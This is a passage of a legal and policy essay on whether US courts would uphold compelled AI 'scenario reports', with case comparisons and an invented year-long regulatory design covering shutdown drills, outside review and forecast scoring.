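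### Whether a forecast of catastrophe is "factual and uncontroversial"

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe is neither factual nor uncontroversial in the ordinary sense of those words, because the event has not happened and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Courts have rejected less dramatic statements. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that judges struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops tell customers how carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, even though people also disputed that danger.

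In a scenario report, the company only has to describe what it would do if the event happened. A developer that writes "if this model reached our threshold in May, our security would be five months late" is mostly describing its own work schedule. That makes the statement easier to defend than SB 261's reports, but judges could still see it as a prediction made within a state-imposed framework.

No court has ruled on AI scenario reports, so the prospects in this table are inferences from the nearest cases.

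| What a developer would have to disclose | Nearest case | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| How long staff took to shut down its AI agents in a drill | A company's own emissions, which the court let California require | Good |
| Its existing policy for a dangerous model | Existing moderation policies, which the *X Corp.* panel suggested a state could require | Fairly good |
| When its next model will cross a threshold | SB 261's predictions about climate risk | Doubtful |
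| Whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable | SB 261's judgements about strategy | Poor |

The disclosures most likely to survive a legal challenge are also among the hardest to fill with boilerplate. For example, if companies must report how many hours a drill took, one can't honestly copy another's figure. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts about products and to avoid imposing the government's view of contested issues. Lawmakers who followed this advice would learn less about a company's reasoning but would get more information that outsiders could check.

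xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, may soon show how courts will treat AI disclosures. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) describes. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny, not the lenient test, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

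xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the lawsuit, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the consequences of a win could be severe.

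### Whether confidential filing helps

Letting developers file their analyses confidentially would not by itself solve the constitutional problem. Another California law required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to prepare reports that the state could demand. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit found that requirement likely unconstitutional. The court rejected California's argument that the law didn't compel speech because the reports were confidential, according to the news site Business 2 Community.

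That law asked businesses to judge whether other people's lawful speech might harm children and then limit access to it. The court objected that this turned companies into "censors for the State", in a passage quoted by the think tank AEI. An AI scenario report could avoid this problem, because asking a developer how soon it could switch off its own agents doesn't require it to judge or restrict anybody's speech.

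Confidentiality might also help a government show that it had chosen a narrow method. A company that answers a regulator's technical questions in private doesn't have to give its customers a contested message, and if the regulator then writes a public summary, that summary is the government's own speech. The company could still argue that requiring it to answer violates the First Amendment, and after *NetChoice* a court could well take that argument seriously.

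Direct regulation raises fewer of these questions because an order to test or contain a model mostly controls conduct. In the SB 261 case, the court named direct regulation of emissions as an alternative to compelled reports. If judges apply that reasoning to AI, companies that defeat a disclosure law may strengthen the case for more intrusive rules.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is a smaller obstacle. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because its competitors don't know it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a government that forces a company to publish one may owe it compensation. Courts consider the company's loss, the law's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

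Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer than the training data law on this point, because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent major loss of life. The judge in the xAI case found the company's takings claim unlikely to succeed because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A developer that wants to withhold something from the public summary of its scenario report should likewise have to identify it to the regulator and explain how a competitor could use it. Otherwise, the exemption would give companies another way to leave out whatever is awkward.

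### One design, followed through a year

In the following invented design, a supervisor sets a scenario for five developers and can act on their answers. The cost estimates assume that a month of expert time costs $50,000 at a developer or outside reviewer and $20,000 at the regulator.

**January: the regulator issues a scenario.** One of the five is the developer in the earlier worked example, with a 16-hour model, a 160-hour threshold that it expects to reach in February of the following year, and security that takes nine months to build. The regulator sends this:

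> It is 1 May. The model you finished this week completes 160-hour tasks. Who may use it, who decides, and what do you do until your security is ready?

If the regulator writes the scenario, developers can't choose easy conditions, as Alyeska did when it assumed calm weather. Six officials working for two months would cost $240,000, or $48,000 for each of five developers. The scenario could still be too mild if the regulator doesn't know what the developers' unreleased models can do. It could also become as predictable as the recessions in the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests. The regulator would therefore withhold a second event until the companies had responded to the first. In the second event, a contractor reports on 20 May that a test environment has been connected to the internet for eleven days.

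In March, the developer files its answer. The company would restrict the model to 40 named staff until October, when its security would be ready, five months late. Its head of security could cut off access without asking the chief executive. After the contractor's warning, staff would find and shut down every affected agent within two hours.

If the analysis took twenty people two months, it would cost $2 million. Confidentiality would make it safer for the company to be specific, though the plan could still be unrealistic or hedged with phrases such as "as appropriate". The regulator would return any answer that lacks a responsible person, a deadline or an action. But the regulator couldn't stop lawyers from softening the text if plaintiffs might later obtain it, so the law would also have to limit the use of these filings in lawsuits.

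**From April to June, an outside reviewer tests the company's answer.** The regulator chooses the reviewer and pays it from a levy on all five developers, so the company under review can't reward a lenient report. The reviewer interviews staff and arranges an unannounced drill. In the drill, shutting down the agents takes nine hours because some run on a contractor's computers that the company had left off its list.

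The drill disproved part of the answer, though events could not disprove the scenario itself. Five reviewers working for two and a half months would cost $625,000, and METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic suggests that a review of this length is realistic. Finding the reviewers may be harder than paying them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so many companies will be competing for the same few people. Reviewers who hope to work for a developer later may also review it too leniently.

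In September, the regulator publishes a summary it has written itself, giving the same few facts about each company, such as how long the drill took and how late the security would have been. A company that prepared carefully gets some credit, which it wouldn't if every filing used the same reassuring language. The regulator discloses the weakness in the company's list of computers only after the company has corrected the list.

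The direct cost is small, but a poor result could drive away a developer's customers and encourage lawsuits. The five companies would therefore press for vaguer wording, and a regulator that depends on their cooperation might agree. Developers could also practise the shutdown drill until they did it well and neglect everything else, which is another reason to change the scenario each year.

The following January, the regulator checks the company's answer from last year against what happened. The company had forecast that its best model would complete 128-hour tasks by now. The measured figure is 200 hours, so the length of task it can complete has doubled every 3.3 months instead of every four, and the model has already passed the threshold. The security measures the company promised for October won't be ready until March.

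Scoring gives the company a reason to be accurate, and two officials could do it in a month for $40,000. Scoring fails if the company changes its measure during the year. One wrong forecast could be bad luck, so the regulator gives more weight to the missed security deadline, which was within the company's control.

**In February, the score leads to a decision.** Under rules set in advance, if a model passes its threshold before the promised security is ready, only the staff finishing that security may use the model until the reviewer confirms that the work is complete. The developer's managers now have a strong reason to care whether the analysis is right, because the result determines what they may do with their best model.

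The paperwork, review and scoring cost about $2.7 million per developer, roughly what Anthropic earned in revenue every 20 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's revenue, a delay that lost a fifth of sales for three months cost $3.4 billion, more than a thousand times as much as the reporting. A company facing that loss has reason to set its threshold too high, promise less security and fight the order in court.

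The regulator would need a law that allows this decision. SB 53 doesn't provide one, but the SAFE AI Act comes much closer with its standards and power to block releases. The bill Anthropic circulated in October would probably not be enough, because the regulator would struggle to convince a judge that a security project running five months late is an imminent catastrophe.
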